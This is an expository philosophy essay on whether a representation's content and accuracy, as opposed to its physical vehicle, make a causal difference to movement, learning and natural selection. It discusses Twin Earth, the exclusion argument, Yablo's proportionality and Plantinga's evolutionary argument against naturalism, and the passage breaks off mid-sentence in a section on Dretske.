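# Can the content of a representation affect learning and selection, or only its physical structure?

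## The question and the concepts it needs

A representation is something that stands for something else. Road maps are representations, and psychologists and neuroscientists usually count beliefs and some patterns of brain activity as representations too. Machine learning researchers use the same word for the internal states of a neural network. Each of these has a physical make-up and a content, which is how it represents the world as being. Philosophers disagree over whether the content ever affects what happens, or whether only the physical make-up does. The disagreement extends to learning and evolution, since many people suppose that both favour creatures that represent the world accurately.

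A traveller wants to reach a village across a river. Her map shows a bridge to the north, so she walks north, crosses it and reaches the village. It is natural to say she got there because her map was accurate. But her eyes received only light from ink on paper. If a flood had already carried the bridge away, the ink would have looked the same and she would have set off in the same direction. What did the map's accuracy contribute to her arrival that the ink did not?

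### Vehicles and contents

Philosophers call the ink on the paper the vehicle, meaning the physical state or structure that does the representing. In a brain the vehicle might be a pattern of firing, and in a neural network a pattern of activation. A vehicle's content is accurate when it matches how things are, and for beliefs, accuracy is the same as truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* opens with the example of a belief whose content is that water is a liquid at room temperature. The belief is true if water is in fact a liquid at that temperature.

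Content in this sense can be wrong, unlike the kind of meaning smoke has when it means fire. If smoke means fire, there is a fire, and if spots mean measles, the patient has measles. But the sentence "Colleen has measles" keeps its meaning even when Colleen is well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* uses this contrast to identify what a theory of thought has to explain, since thoughts, like sentences, are often false.

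For the same reason, carrying information about something is not enough to represent it. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) compared how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists talk about representation. The most permissive usage they found counts any internal state that depends statistically on a condition as representing that condition, so a person's heart rate represents her excitement. Stricter usages require that the system could use the information for its goals, or that it does use it. The permissive usage has trouble explaining mistakes. Suppose a person puts on prism glasses that flip the image entering her eyes, and reaches left for a cup that is on her right. Her visual states carry as much information about the cup as anyone else's, so the amount of information cannot explain why she misses. A more natural explanation is that she misrepresents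 where the cup is.

Landau and Keren (2026) raise a similar worry about machine learning in *The Concept of Representation in ML*. In that field, "representation" usually means an internal encoding that a model can use to perform some operation. This usage works well for engineers, but Landau and Keren argue that to show a network represents something in the stronger sense, researchers would have to identify the vehicles, trace their causal role in the processing and explain how they contribute to success and failure at a task.

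### Twin Earth

Hilary Putnam argued that the content of a person's beliefs depends partly on things outside her. He made the argument with a story that he published first in *Meaning and Reference* (1973) and then at greater length in *The meaning of 'meaning'* (1975).

Putnam imagines a planet, Twin Earth, that resembles Earth in almost every respect. Some of its people speak English. The liquid in its lakes and seas falls as rain, quenches thirst and tastes like water, and at normal temperatures and pressures nobody could tell it from water. But its chemical formula is not H2O; it is a long and complicated one that Putnam shortens to XYZ. Visitors from Earth would at first take the liquid for water, but after some chemistry they would report that on Twin Earth the word "water" means XYZ.

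Putnam then moves the story back to 1750, before chemists on either planet knew any of this. Oscar lives on Earth and Twin Oscar on Twin Earth, and the two are exact duplicates in appearance, feelings, thoughts and interior monologue. Putnam argues that Oscar's word "water" still applies to H2O and Twin Oscar's to XYZ, just as their descendants' words do in 1950. His reason is that a speaker who points at a glass and says "this is water" means the word to cover whatever is the same liquid as the stuff she and her community have been calling "water". Whether two samples are the same liquid is a scientific question, and speakers can get it wrong for centuries. So the speaker's inner state does not settle what the word applies to.

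Colin McGinn and Tyler Burge pointed out that the argument applies to beliefs as well as words. Oscar believes that water is wet. Twin Oscar has never seen, drunk or discussed water, and his matching belief is about XYZ. (Human bodies are mostly water, so the Oscars cannot be exact duplicates, but Putnam's other examples avoid this problem. In one, the pots called "aluminum" on Twin Earth are made of molybdenum.) Burge added a case that depends on how other people use a word rather than on chemistry. A man believes that he has arthritis in his thigh, which is false because arthritis affects only the joints. If he had grown up with the same inner life in a community that used "arthritis" for rheumatic ailments generally, his belief would have had a different content and might have been true.

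Content externalism is the view that content depends partly on a thinker's surroundings or history, so that physical duplicates can differ in what they think. Putnam's claim that meanings are not in the head can wrongly suggest that thoughts are located outside the head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind* answers this with a comparison from Donald Davidson. A patch of red skin counts as sunburn only if the sun produced it, yet the sunburn is on the skin. Similarly, if Judy and Trudy are identical twins, a photograph is of Judy because she was in front of the camera, not because of anything in the print itself.

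Some philosophers reject the conclusion. Gabriel Segal notes that people have reasoned and acted on concepts of witches and phlogiston, though these concepts pick out nothing in the world. Since it makes no difference to the reasoning whether such things exist, he suspects that the explanatory content is internal. Others accept externalism about ordinary content but also look for a second kind, narrow content, which a thinker's intrinsic properties completely determine, so that Oscar and Twin Oscar must share it. On structural accounts, a map or a brain state represents what it does at least partly because the pattern of relations among vehicles mirrors relations among things in the world.

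On either proposal, a representation's accuracy depends partly on the world. Even if the ink alone determined the content of the traveller's map, the map's accuracy would still depend on whether the bridge is standing. This dependence is uncontroversial, unlike externalism about content, and people usually mean accuracy when they say that evolution or training rewards a good picture of the world.

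### What it takes to make a difference

Whether accuracy matters to an outcome depends on what counts as mattering. A widely used answer ties causes to what would happen if someone changed them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* sets out a version due to James Woodward, on which X is causally relevant to Y if an intervention on X, in some set of background circumstances, would change Y. An intervention is a surgical change to X, and it has to meet four conditions:

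- it alone sets the value of X, overriding X's usual causes;
- it does not affect Y by any route that bypasses X;
- it does not itself come from something that affects Y by another route;
- it leaves the other causes of Y as they were.

A doctor who hands out a useless drug and sees patients recover because the treatment raised their hopes has broken the second condition. An experimenter who moves a barometer's needle by hand, but looks up the air pressure first and sets the needle to match, has broken the third. Storms will go on following low readings, and the needle will still have nothing to do with them. When the conditions do hold, the size of the effect is a difference between two values:

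Y(do x, B) − Y(do x′, B)

Here "do x" means that an intervention sets X to x, not just that X is observed to have that value. B stands for the background circumstances.

Woodward's account does not require a cause to transfer energy to its effect. A gardener's failure to water a plant can cause its death, because the plant would have lived if she had watered it, although no energy passes from the failure to the plant. The account therefore leaves open whether a representation's accuracy could be a cause. Theories that require such a transfer rule this out, since a match between a map and a valley transmits nothing.

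The barometer also illustrates screening off, a term that Hans Reichenbach introduced. One factor screens off another from an effect when, once the first is fixed, the second makes no further difference to the effect. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, C screens off A from B when P(B | A & C) = P(B | C). In an invented example, storms follow 70 of 100 days of low pressure and 10 of 100 days of high pressure. The barometer reads correctly nine times in ten, and its errors have nothing to do with the weather. Storms then follow 64 of the 100 low readings and only 16 of the 100 high ones, so the reading seems to matter. But among the days of low pressure, storms follow 63 of the 90 low readings and 7 of the 10 high ones, which is 70% in both cases, so the pressure screens off the reading from the storm.

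The suspicion is that a representation's content has no effects of its own, and that all the effects come from its vehicle, the physical structure that carries the content. A barometer reading is similar in that it changes with the air pressure but doesn't cause the weather. If a traveller reads a map and turns north, the ink, the light and the state of her brain seem to explain her turn, and whether the map is accurate seems to add nothing to the explanation.

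### Selection of and selection for

To discuss learning and evolution, we also need the distinction between "selection of" and "selection for", which the philosopher of biology Elliott Sober drew using his son's toy. Sober's 1984 essay *Force and Disposition in Evolutionary Theory* describes a closed cylinder containing balls and a stack of perforated discs, with the largest holes in the top disc and smaller ones in each disc below. When the cylinder is shaken, the smallest balls fall to the bottom and the larger ones stop at the levels above. Balls of the same size also share a colour, and the smallest are black. There is therefore selection of black balls as much as of small ones. But there is selection for smallness only, because a small ball painted pink would still fall to the bottom.

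In the biological version, according to *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (Sober 2008), there is selection *of* a trait when individuals with it are fitter on average than those without it, and selection *for* the trait when having it causes individuals to survive and reproduce better.

Sober was answering Jerry Fodor, who had argued that when two traits always occur together, nothing in nature could determine which one selection is for. Fodor thought that only a mind that does the choosing or general laws about which traits are fitter could determine this, and he believed in neither. He accepted that the toy selects for one property over another because of how its mechanism works. Sober replied that nature has mechanisms too, and that biologists have good evidence of selection for DDT resistance in agricultural pests. Sober's argument is the stronger one, because if causal facts can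 distinguish selection for size from selection for colour in the toy, it is hard to see why they could not make the same kind of distinction in a population of insects.

That does not settle whether there is selection for accuracy. If animals with true beliefs about predators leave more offspring, there is selection of animals with true beliefs, but it does not follow that there is selection for truth. True beliefs come with particular arrangements of neurons, and those arrangements might be the cause, like size in the example, while truth only accompanies them, like colour.

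### Movement, success and retention

Some of the disagreement comes from confusing three effects that content might have. The first is a movement, such as the traveller's walk north. The second is the success of that movement, which here means that she reaches the village. The third is retention, meaning that the disposition behind the movement persists. She may keep trusting that map, or that way of reading maps, because it served her well, and evolution may preserve a tendency in a species over many generations because it served their ancestors.

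Twin Earth shows how the first two can differ. Oscar lives on Earth and his duplicate lives on Twin Earth, and each wants what he calls "water". Each turns a tap with the same hand motion, but Oscar gets water and his duplicate gets XYZ. Fodor held that this does not show a difference in their causal powers, because it is unfair to compare them in different environments. An astronaut who lifts a hundred-kilogram weight on the Moon is not thereby stronger than someone who fails to lift it on Earth. Burge answered, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that scientists usually identify causal powers relative to a normal environment. They distinguish a heart from an organ whose function is to pump waste, even if a surgeon could replace one with the other. Both can be right, because Fodor's test suits the question of what moves the hand but leaves open what explains why one man gets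 water and the other XYZ.

The map example shows this more simply. Imagine two valleys, one with its bridge to the north and one with its bridge to the south, and a correct map of each. A traveller with the northern map walks north in either valley, but reaches the bridge only in the first. With the southern map, she walks south in either valley and reaches the bridge only in the second. We can predict which way she walks from the map alone, but to predict whether she reaches the bridge, we also need to know whether the map matches the valley. A sceptic will say that the ink and the position of the bridge together already explain her arrival, so there is no need to mention accuracy as something extra. This is a serious reply, but a sceptic who makes it concedes that the ink alone does not explain her arrival.

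The distinction between movement and success becomes less clear over time. If the bridge on the map is missing, the traveller sees this at the river, stops and turns round, so the map's inaccuracy has then changed her movements as well. Timothy Williamson's defence of externalist content relies on this kind of case. Actions that take a while involve repeated interaction with the environment, and he thinks that contents that include the environment explain these actions better than inner states do.

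Whether a learner keeps a representation usually depends on success, though not strictly. A traveller with a wrong map may meet a farmer with a boat, arrive anyway and keep the map. So accuracy could matter to success on most occasions and still only weakly affect what a learner keeps.

### The puzzle

People explain one another's actions by content all the time. Someone puts a bucket over a fire because she believes that the water in it is frozen, and would not have done so, to take the example in PhilPapers' *externalism and mental causation*, if she had believed that it was steaming hot. Set beside the rest of this, such explanations lead to trouble. Each of the following claims looks true by itself:

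1. What a system does at a given moment depends only on its physical state at that moment and on the physical influences that reach it.
2. Two systems can share their physical state, and be under the same influences, while their representations differ in content and accuracy.
3. If a property can vary while everything that an effect depends on stays the same, the property makes no difference to that effect.
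4. Content, and accuracy above all, makes a difference to what people and animals do, and through that to what they learn and what evolution preserves.

The first three claims together imply that content makes no difference to what a system does at any moment, which contradicts the fourth. Defenders of narrow content reject the second claim about content, but they cannot reject it about accuracy. Defenders of the exclusion argument, which holds that physical causes leave no causal role for content, reject the fourth. Teleosemantics, the family of theories on which a state's content comes from the functions it acquired through selection or learning, offers a way to keep the fourth by looking at how the system came to have its present structure.

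The conflict is more serious for some effects than for others. For a single movement, the first claim is very plausible, and accuracy seems to make no difference. The claim hardly applies to success, which depends on more than the system's physical state. Retention is the difficult case because a learner's brain changes only in response to physical signals that reach it, such as the taste of food, but which signals reach it depends partly on whether its earlier actions succeeded.

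## The argument that content has no effects and that selection is blind to truth

In 1988, Fred Dretske gave the example of a soprano whose high note shatters a glass. Her words have a meaning, but the glass breaks because of the sound's pitch and loudness, and it would still have broken if she had sung a nonsense syllable. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* quotes this example as the start of his inquiry into meaning. Dretske thought meaning does sometimes have effects of its own, and he wanted to know how those cases differ from the soprano's. Defenders of the exclusion argument think there are no such cases, at least where the effect is a bodily movement.

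### The exclusion argument

The argument takes its name from a principle about causes. Stephen Yablo, in *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, illustrates the principle with a boy in a Ray Bradbury novel who points at his town before dawn and gives it orders. The courthouse clock booms and the sun comes up. But the clock's cogwheels and clapper had already guaranteed the boom, so the boy's orders contributed nothing to it. In general, if factors distinct from X guarantee an outcome, then X is causally irrelevant to that outcome. Applied to content, this principle gives the first three claims of the puzzle a more exact form:

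1. The physical properties of a body, together with the physical influences that reach it, suffice for each of its movements.
2. Two bodies can share all of these properties and influences while their inner states differ in content, and they then move alike.
3. If a property can differ while everything sufficient for an effect stays the same, and the effect stays the same too, the property is not causally relevant to that effect.
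4. So content is not causally relevant to movement.

The claim about sufficiency is an instance of the completeness of the physical, the principle that every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003), the usual evidence for it is that scientists have explained a great many physical events without needing a purely mental cause. Most philosophers accept completeness, though a few would rather give it up than abandon the everyday explanations that seem to conflict with it. The claim about duplicates comes from the Twin Earth thought experiment, in which physically identical people have thoughts with different contents because their environments differ. Duplicates can also differ in accuracy if both represent a bridge that is missing from only one of their environments.

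A vending machine shows why we should expect duplicates to move alike. A coin is a genuine quarter only if a United States mint produced it, but a counterfeit of the right size, weight and metal works equally well because the machine responds only to what the coin is like now. If the content of a brain state depends on the thinker's surroundings and history, then content, like the coin's origin, seems to make no difference to how the thinker moves.

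Yablo points out that there are two separate threats to the causal role of content. The threat from below is that neurons cause everything beliefs are supposed to cause, even when the beliefs have content that any duplicate of the thinker must share. The threat from within is that the thinker's internal states cause all of it, so the outside conditions that help to fix content have no effect. Only the threat from within depends on externalism, and a reply to one threat may not answer the other.

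### Program explanation

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit answered that a property can matter to an effect without producing it. In an example of Putnam's, a square peg will not go into a round hole. The exact positions of the atoms in the peg and the board guarantee this result, but any other arrangement of atoms that made the peg square and the hole round would have guaranteed it too. In Jackson and Pettit's terminology, the shapes program for the result. A property's realizer is the lower-level state that amounts to having the property on a given occasion. In *The Program Model, Difference-makers, and the Exclusion Problem*, Pettit says that a higher-level property programs for an effect when its actual realizer brings the effect about and any other possible realizer would have done so too.

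Jaegwon Kim, who did much to develop the exclusion argument, objected that this makes higher-level properties informative without making them causes. In his view, when we mention the peg's shape, we learn only that some arrangement of atoms caused the result. But the shape easily passes Woodward's test for causal relevance, because a carpenter who rounds off the corners can push the peg in. If beliefs stand to neurons as the peg's shape stands to its atoms, the causal role of neurons is only a weak reason to doubt that beliefs are causes too.

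The threat from within is harder to meet in this way. Suppose Oscar believes that there is water in the tap. Whichever brain state realizes this belief, a thirsty man who has it will turn the tap, so the belief plausibly programs for the turning. Pettit notes that a property makes a difference only if its absence also programs for the absence of the effect. But Twin Oscar lacks the belief about water and still turns his tap.

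Accuracy does worse, because it does not program for any particular movement. An accurate map of one valley sends the traveller in the opposite direction from an accurate map of the other. Accuracy does program for her reaching the bridge.

### Proportionality

Yablo himself replies that a cause should contain about as much detail as its effect requires. The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021) retells his best-known example, a pigeon named Sophie who has learned to peck at red targets and nothing else. Someone shows her a scarlet target and she pecks. Yablo says that the target's being red caused the peck and that its being scarlet did not. He considers scarlet too specific because Sophie would have pecked at crimson too.

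Yablo makes this precise with a counterfactual version of Reichenbach's probabilistic notion of screening off. On his definition, x screens off y from an effect if the effect would still have occurred had x occurred without y. He then requires that none of a cause's parts screen it off, and that the cause screen off anything it is part of. He uses "part" in a logical sense. Being red is part of being scarlet because anything scarlet is red and something more. Sophie would still have pecked if the target had been red but not scarlet, so the redness screens off the scarlet. Similarly, if a man would still have winced with a different neural basis for his pain, his pain is a better candidate for the cause of the wince than his exact brain state.

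Critics doubt that pain is related to brain states as red is to scarlet. Nothing can be both scarlet and crimson all over, but *Crimson brain, red mind* argues that the physical states underlying a mental state do not exclude one another in this way. The preference for generality can also go too far. Sophie might peck if someone fed her, tickled her chin or stimulated her cerebellum with a current. Ezra Rubenstein explains in *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* that proportionality then appears to favour "a red target, or food, or a tickle, or a current" as the cause of her peck, which nobody wants to say. Yablo suggests weighing proportionality against how natural a property is. Rubenstein adds that a defender of exclusion can concede that the brain state is too specific to be *the* cause and still insist that it was sufficient. Opponents would then have to argue directly against the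 exclusion principle.

Proportionality also seems to make the threat from within worse. Oscar and his twin stretch out their hands alike, so the difference between wanting water and wanting XYZ looks as superfluous as the difference between scarlet and crimson. Yablo replies that his rule disqualifies a cause only when one of its own parts screens it off. The rule does count against descriptions of a belief that specify the thinker's whole inner state and then add facts about the surroundings. But other descriptions specify very little about the inner state. For example, Yablo gets anxious whenever he believes that he is in Paris, and he might come to think so in indefinitely many ways. No particular inner state is part of believing that one is in Paris, so no inner state can disqualify the belief as a cause by screening it off.

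To disqualify such a belief, an opponent would need a much stricter rule, on which a cause must screen off every rival candidate and no rival may screen it off. Yablo calls this superproportionality and argues that hardly anything would satisfy it. Lighting a fuse would not cause the explosion, because the last centimetre of burning fuse screens off the lighting. He also offers a rough calculation. Suppose that each question of whether one candidate screens off another is settled by a coin toss. A given candidate then survives a single rival with a chance of 1/4, and the chance that none of *n* candidates survives is

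(1 − (1/4)ⁿ⁻¹)ⁿ

This is 56% for two candidates and 98% for five. The coin tosses are artificial, as Yablo partly admits, but the fuse example supports the same point without them.

Yablo's defence shows that an inner state does not automatically deprive content of its causal role, but not that a change in content alone would change a movement. If we hold Oscar's brain and stimuli fixed and vary only what his belief is about, his hand moves in the same way, and that is the result that matters on Woodward's test. Yablo has a more convincing example, but the effect in it is winning a prize, not a movement. A game-show contestant wins because his beliefs about snack food are mostly correct. He would still have won if the host had asked other questions about snacks, or if the facts about salty food had been different and his beliefs had differed to match. The particular beliefs and facts are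 more detail than the win requires, and the match between them is about the right amount.

### Wide properties as causes

A more radical reply denies that what a state can do depends only on what is inside the skin. Lalor (1997), in *It Is What You Think*, imagines a man called Thrifty Theo who wants to buy briquets for his grill. Theo cannot tell a briquet from a similar lump, and he does not know that briquets are compressed coal dust. He looks up a dealer in the telephone directory, and the dealer sells him briquets. In a community that used the word "briquet" for lumps of something else, an identical Theo would have come home with those instead. Lalor concludes that the powers of Theo's desire depend partly on the dealer, the directory and the way his neighbours talk. All of these are physical and affect one another in ordinary ways, so the view does not require action at a distance.

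Lalor is right about the shopping, but both Theos make the same finger movements when they dial, so his example does not help settle the dispute between Fodor and Burge.

Others describe the effect differently. Suppose that Lilian, a character in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, reaches for a glass because she believes that it contains water. Her arm movement is also an attempt to get water, and the content of her belief seems relevant to it under that description. But as the encyclopedia notes, we call the movement an attempt to get water because a belief about water led to it, so the connection may reflect only how we describe actions, not what produces them.

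One could also argue that Lilian's movement depended on her belief about the water, since without that belief her arm would have stayed still. This is true, because the most similar situation in which she lacks the belief is one where her brain is different, not one where the world's water has been replaced with XYZ. In *Mental Causation by Counterfactual Dependence* (2019), Kroedel argues that an event is a cause of any later event that depends on it in this way. Suppose that someone holds an aluminium ladder against a power line and gets a fatal shock. Nearly everything that conducts electricity is opaque, so if the ladder had not been opaque, it would not have been a conductor, and he would have lived. By Kroedel's principle, the ladder's opacity caused his death. Kroedel accepts this, but adds that the opacity has little explanatory relevance.

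Content could be a cause of movement in the same weak sense. An engineer could test whether a ladder's opacity matters by building one from a rare transparent conductor, and that ladder would kill just as surely. Twin Earth is the corresponding test for content, and the duplicate still reaches for the glass even though its inner state has a different content. Kroedel also restricts his principle to properties that are reasonably intrinsic, and content that depends on distant lakes and how other people use words may not qualify. So for a single movement, with the inner state held fixed, these replies do not defeat the exclusion argument against externally fixed content and accuracy.

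### Plantinga's extension to evolution

Alvin Plantinga, in *Evolution versus Naturalism*, extends the argument to natural selection, as part of his case that nobody can rationally accept both evolution and the view that there is no God. If materialists are right, he says, a belief is a neural structure that has both neural properties, such as the number of its neurons and their rates of firing, and a content. The neural properties make muscles contract, and selection preserves whatever leads to adaptive behaviour. If content plays no part in producing behaviour, then neither does truth. Creatures with mostly false beliefs could then behave exactly like creatures with mostly true ones, and selection would not favour the true beliefs over the false. Patricia Churchland, a philosopher of neuroscience who does not share Plantinga's religious aims, had already written in 1987 that a nervous system's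 main job is to get the parts of the body where they should be, and that truth "definitely takes the hindmost".

Plantinga does not take it as certain that content is inert. He puts the probability at roughly 0.7. If content is inert, he gives a 0.2 chance that a creature's ways of forming beliefs are reliable, and if it is not, he allows 0.9. Writing R for reliability and C for the claim that content affects behaviour, the total is

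P(R) = P(R | C) × P(C) + P(R | not C) × P(not C) = 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.41

He admits that the figures are very rough. His own alternative, in which C and its denial are equally likely, raises the total to 0.55 and makes reliability more likely than not, even though he says the figures can change a good deal without much effect on the result. The result depends almost entirely on how strong the exclusion argument is.

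Even if content affects behaviour, Plantinga thinks truth might not matter, because behaviour depends on desires as well as beliefs. His example is Paul, a prehistoric hominid who sees a tiger and runs. Paul may run because he believes the tiger is dangerous and wants to live. But he may instead run because he wants to pet the tiger and believes that running away is the best way to do it, or because he thinks the tiger's appearance is the starting signal for a race.

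### A hundred beliefs

Plantinga also has an answer for materialists who hold that content simply is a neural property, and so has whatever effects that property has. He replies that the property would move the muscles in the same way whether the belief was true or false. That a belief is adaptive therefore gives us no reason to think it true, and he sets the chance of its being true at about one half. He counts a creature's faculties as reliable only if at least three quarters of its beliefs are true. For 100 independent beliefs, the chance of this is the chance of getting at least 75 heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin:

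P(at least 75 true) = [C(100, 75) + C(100, 76) + … + C(100, 100)] / 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00000028

Here C(100, *k*) is the number of ways of choosing *k* beliefs out of 100. The result is about 3 in 10 million, which fits Plantinga's upper bound of one in a million. For 1,000 beliefs, he gives less than 10⁻⁵⁸.

The independence assumption is responsible for how small these numbers are. A creature's beliefs share concepts, senses and habits of inference, so they tend to be right or wrong together. Suppose, for illustration, that the 100 beliefs fall into equal groups, that all the beliefs in a group are true or all are false, and that each group has even odds:

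| How the 100 beliefs are grouped | Chance that at least 75 are true |
|---|---|
| 100 separate beliefs | 3 in 10 million |
| 10 groups of 10 | 5% |
| 4 groups of 25 | 31% |
| 1 group of 100 | 50% |

In *Against “Sensible” Naturalism* (2007), Plantinga replies that even if the beliefs are as dependent as possible, the chance of reliability cannot exceed one half, which he considers low enough for his argument. That limit is correct if the beliefs are either all true or all false, but some other patterns allow a slightly higher chance. Suppose there is a two-thirds chance that a random 75 of the 100 beliefs are true and the others false, and a one-third chance that none are true. Each belief still has an even chance of being true, but the chance of reliability is two thirds.

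Plantinga's result depends more on the even odds than on the independence of the beliefs. If 100 independent beliefs each had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that fewer than 75 were true would be about 4 in a million. Independence only makes the share of true beliefs likely to be close to the chance that each one is true. Plantinga sets that chance at even odds because of his premise that truth makes no difference to whether a belief is adaptive, so his critics do best to attack that premise.

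### Whether any content could go with any behaviour

Stephen Law argues in *Plantinga's Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism refuted* that we cannot pair just any content with just any neural structure, because a belief's content depends partly on the behaviour it causes. He illustrates this with a points system in which a state has content M if it scores at least 30 points, with 20 for property A, 15 for B, 20 for C and minus 12 for D. Another content, N, also requires 30 points, with 20 for D, 15 for E, 20 for F and minus 12 for A. A state with properties A and B scores 35 for M and minus 12 for N, so it has content M. Suppose A, C, D and F are dispositions to behave in certain ways in certain situations. If the behaviour associated with A and C helps a creature survive, and the behaviour associated with D and F harms it, selection will leave more creatures with content M than with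 content N.

Real beliefs would have more complicated constraints of the same kind. Law describes a thirsty man who will die unless he walks five miles south, to the only water he can reach. Suppose that some neural structure, combined with a strong desire for water, typically makes people walk five miles south. That structure is much more likely to be the belief that there is water five miles south than the belief that there is water to the north, or that Paris is the capital of Bolivia. So a belief that leads the man south to the water is probably true, while one that sends him north to his death is probably false. Law stresses that this link between survival and true belief holds even if content has no effects, because a structure's effects on behaviour still constrain what its content can be.

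If Law is right, adaptive behaviour is evidence of true belief, and Plantinga's even odds are too low. But if content is inert, Law describes only selection *of* true beliefs, in Sober's sense, and not selection *for* their truth. Truth would be like the colour of the balls in Sober's toy, which has no effect on how they are sorted.

Law's example also fixes the man's desire, while Plantinga's Paul has strange desires as well as strange beliefs. We can detect some of these combinations by observing Paul in more situations. If he believes that running away is the best way to pet an animal, he will also run from the puppies he wants to pet, and someone who watches him for long enough will notice. More observation does not help with another of Plantinga's cases, in which Paul thinks that every plant and animal is a witch. He believes that this witch bears sweet fruit and that one bites, and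 if no witches exist, perhaps all of these beliefs are false. He would still eat and flee at the right times. But counting whole beliefs as true or false hides the fact that Paul is right about which things feed him and which bite, and that this part of his beliefs guides what he does.

Boudry and Vlerick (2014), in *Natural Selection Does Care about Truth*, accuse Plantinga of treating contents as arbitrary labels. They compare him to someone who swaps the labels on the 3 and 4 keys of a calculator and claims that it would give the same results even if its keys had different meanings. A key represents the number 3 because of how it connects to the rest of the machine, whatever its label. By the same reasoning, a state is not the belief that a snake is dangerous if it never disposes anyone to avoid the snake, even someone who fears snakebite and thinks avoidance would help.

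Boudry and Vlerick go too far when they call it incoherent to suppose that the same neural state could have had a different content. Externalists suppose this about Oscar and his twin, and Boudry and Vlerick allow in a note that content may depend on the brain together with its environment. But Twin Earth does little to support Plantinga's argument, because content that varies with the environment in this way is not an arbitrary label. Twin Oscar's belief is about a different liquid, but that liquid is what comes out of his tap, so his belief is as true as Oscar's.

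### Plantinga's answer to Draper

The philosopher Paul Draper raised a simpler objection to Plantinga, that the long survival of a species is strong evidence that its members' faculties are reliable, because false beliefs lead to harmful behaviour. In reply, Plantinga grants for the sake of argument that beliefs cause behaviour by virtue of their content. He asks us to suppose that the first creature to have a belief was an early member of *C. elegans*, a tiny worm. Some neural property gives one of the worm's states a content, and the property is adaptive because of the behaviour that results. Plantinga says that nothing in this story makes the content more likely to be true than false, and that the same holds for every later belief.

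Plantinga then imagines a man in a bathtub with an alligator. The man believes that the alligator is a mermaid, or that he is sitting under a tree eating mangoes. The false belief need not harm him as long as his neurons make him leap out of the tub. A frog may have no beliefs at all, yet it catches flies using indicators, which are neural structures that vary with the fly's path and control the tongue. Plantinga concludes that survival requires indicators that track the surroundings but does not require true beliefs.

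Boudry and Vlerick object that he conflates two claims. Many organisms survive without beliefs, but it does not follow that a creature that relies on beliefs can survive with false ones. Similarly, most animals live without wings, but a bird that depends on flight still needs good ones.

Plantinga concedes that surviving animals must have inner states that track predators, food and mates, which means that selection is sensitive to at least one kind of agreement between inner states and the world. He denies only that this agreement makes beliefs true. To separate tracking from truth, he has to suppose that a state can track alligators and control escape from them while its content is about mermaids. On theories that derive a state's content from what it tracks or from what it does for the animal, this is impossible, or at least very unusual. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews criticizes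 a volume on the argument by Plantinga and eleven of his critics for not discussing Ruth Millikan's theory, which is of this kind. Plantinga does mention Dretske's, but rejects it because, he argues, it cannot distinguish between logically equivalent beliefs. That is a real difficulty for a theory of human belief, but it gives no reason to expect a state that tracks alligators to be about mermaids.

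### From movement to fitness

Plantinga's claim that a belief would be just as adaptive if it were false is ambiguous, because a true belief could have been false in two ways. Its content could have been different while the world stayed the same, as when the man in the tub takes the alligator for a mermaid. He still leaps away from a real alligator and survives, so his fitness does not suffer. Alternatively, the world could have been different while the content stayed the same, and then fitness can suffer. Boudry and Vlerick give the example of an early hominid who believes that a mushroom is not poisonous. He eats it whether or not he is right, and is poisoned if he is wrong.

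Suppose a hominid is deciding whether to sleep in a cave. The exclusion argument concerns what he does, but his fitness also depends on where he does it. In invented units of fitness, a night in an empty cave is worth 2, a night in a cave with a bear is worth −10, and a night outside is worth 0.

| What she believes | What she does | Result if there is no bear | Result if there is a bear |
|---|---|---|---|
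| The cave is empty | Goes in | 2 | −10 |
| There is a bear in the cave | Stays out | 0 | 0 |

The exclusion argument is correct that her neural state settles whether she enters the cave, and that a bear she has not noticed makes no difference to her movements on the way. But if she believes that the cave is empty, her night is worth 12 units more when the belief is true than when it is false. A property can therefore make no difference to a movement and still accompany a large difference in fitness. The inference from "content does not affect movement" to "truth is invisible to selection" overlooks her surroundings, which also affect her fitness.

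Even in this example, selection can favour a creature with fewer true beliefs. If one cave in five has a bear, a hominid who always believes that caves are empty is right four times in five but averages −0.4 units a night, which is worse than the average of 0 for one who always believes that there is a bear. A hominid who is right about every cave averages 1.6. Boudry and Vlerick accept that selection can favour some false beliefs when one kind of error does more harm than another, and formal models of selection show more exactly when this happens.

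Suppose two hominids with the same brain state walk into caves with exactly the same steps, but one cave is empty and the other has a bear in it. Only the hominid in the empty cave is likely to leave descendants. A defender of exclusion can still give the sceptic's reply about the ink and the bridge, substituting the hominid's brain for the ink and the bear for the bridge, but that is a different argument from the one about duplicates.

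## How a history of learning or selection could make content a cause

If a creature's inner state stays the same, changing what that state represents does not change how the creature moves. Dretske accepted that neurons move muscles, but he asked why a particular inner state produces one movement and not another. In his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*, he argued that the answer sometimes involves what the state represents. His theory is a form of teleosemantics in which a state in an animal's brain gets its function from the animal's history of learning.

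### From the thermostat to the rat

Dretske counts a movement as part of a system's behaviour only if its cause lies inside the system. If Clyde pushes Bonnie's arm, it moves, but Bonnie has not done anything. If she turns the steering wheel to avoid a child, an event in her brain causes the movement. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, use this contrast to introduce Dretske's proposal that behaviour is a process in which an internal state C causes a movement M. Explaining the behaviour then means explaining why C causes M, not only why M happened.

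Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, illustrates the difference with a thermostat that turns on his heater when the temperature drops below 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The drop is the triggering cause because it starts the process, but it does not explain why the thermostat turns on the heater rather than the washing machine. The reason is that somebody connected the thermostat to the heater, and Dretske calls that the structuring cause. In *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, Dretske gives the example of a computer mouse, whose movement triggers the cursor's movement but has that effect because of the hardware and programming. Lockery and Stich imagine a friend whose garage door opens whenever the day gets warm. We could trace every step from his thermostat to the motor and still not know whether he connected them to cool the house, to let the dog out or as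 a joke.

The working part of such a thermostat is a strip of two metals that bends as the temperature changes. In Dretske's terms, the bend indicates the temperature. On the strict definition that Ludwig reports, a state S indicates a condition F only if

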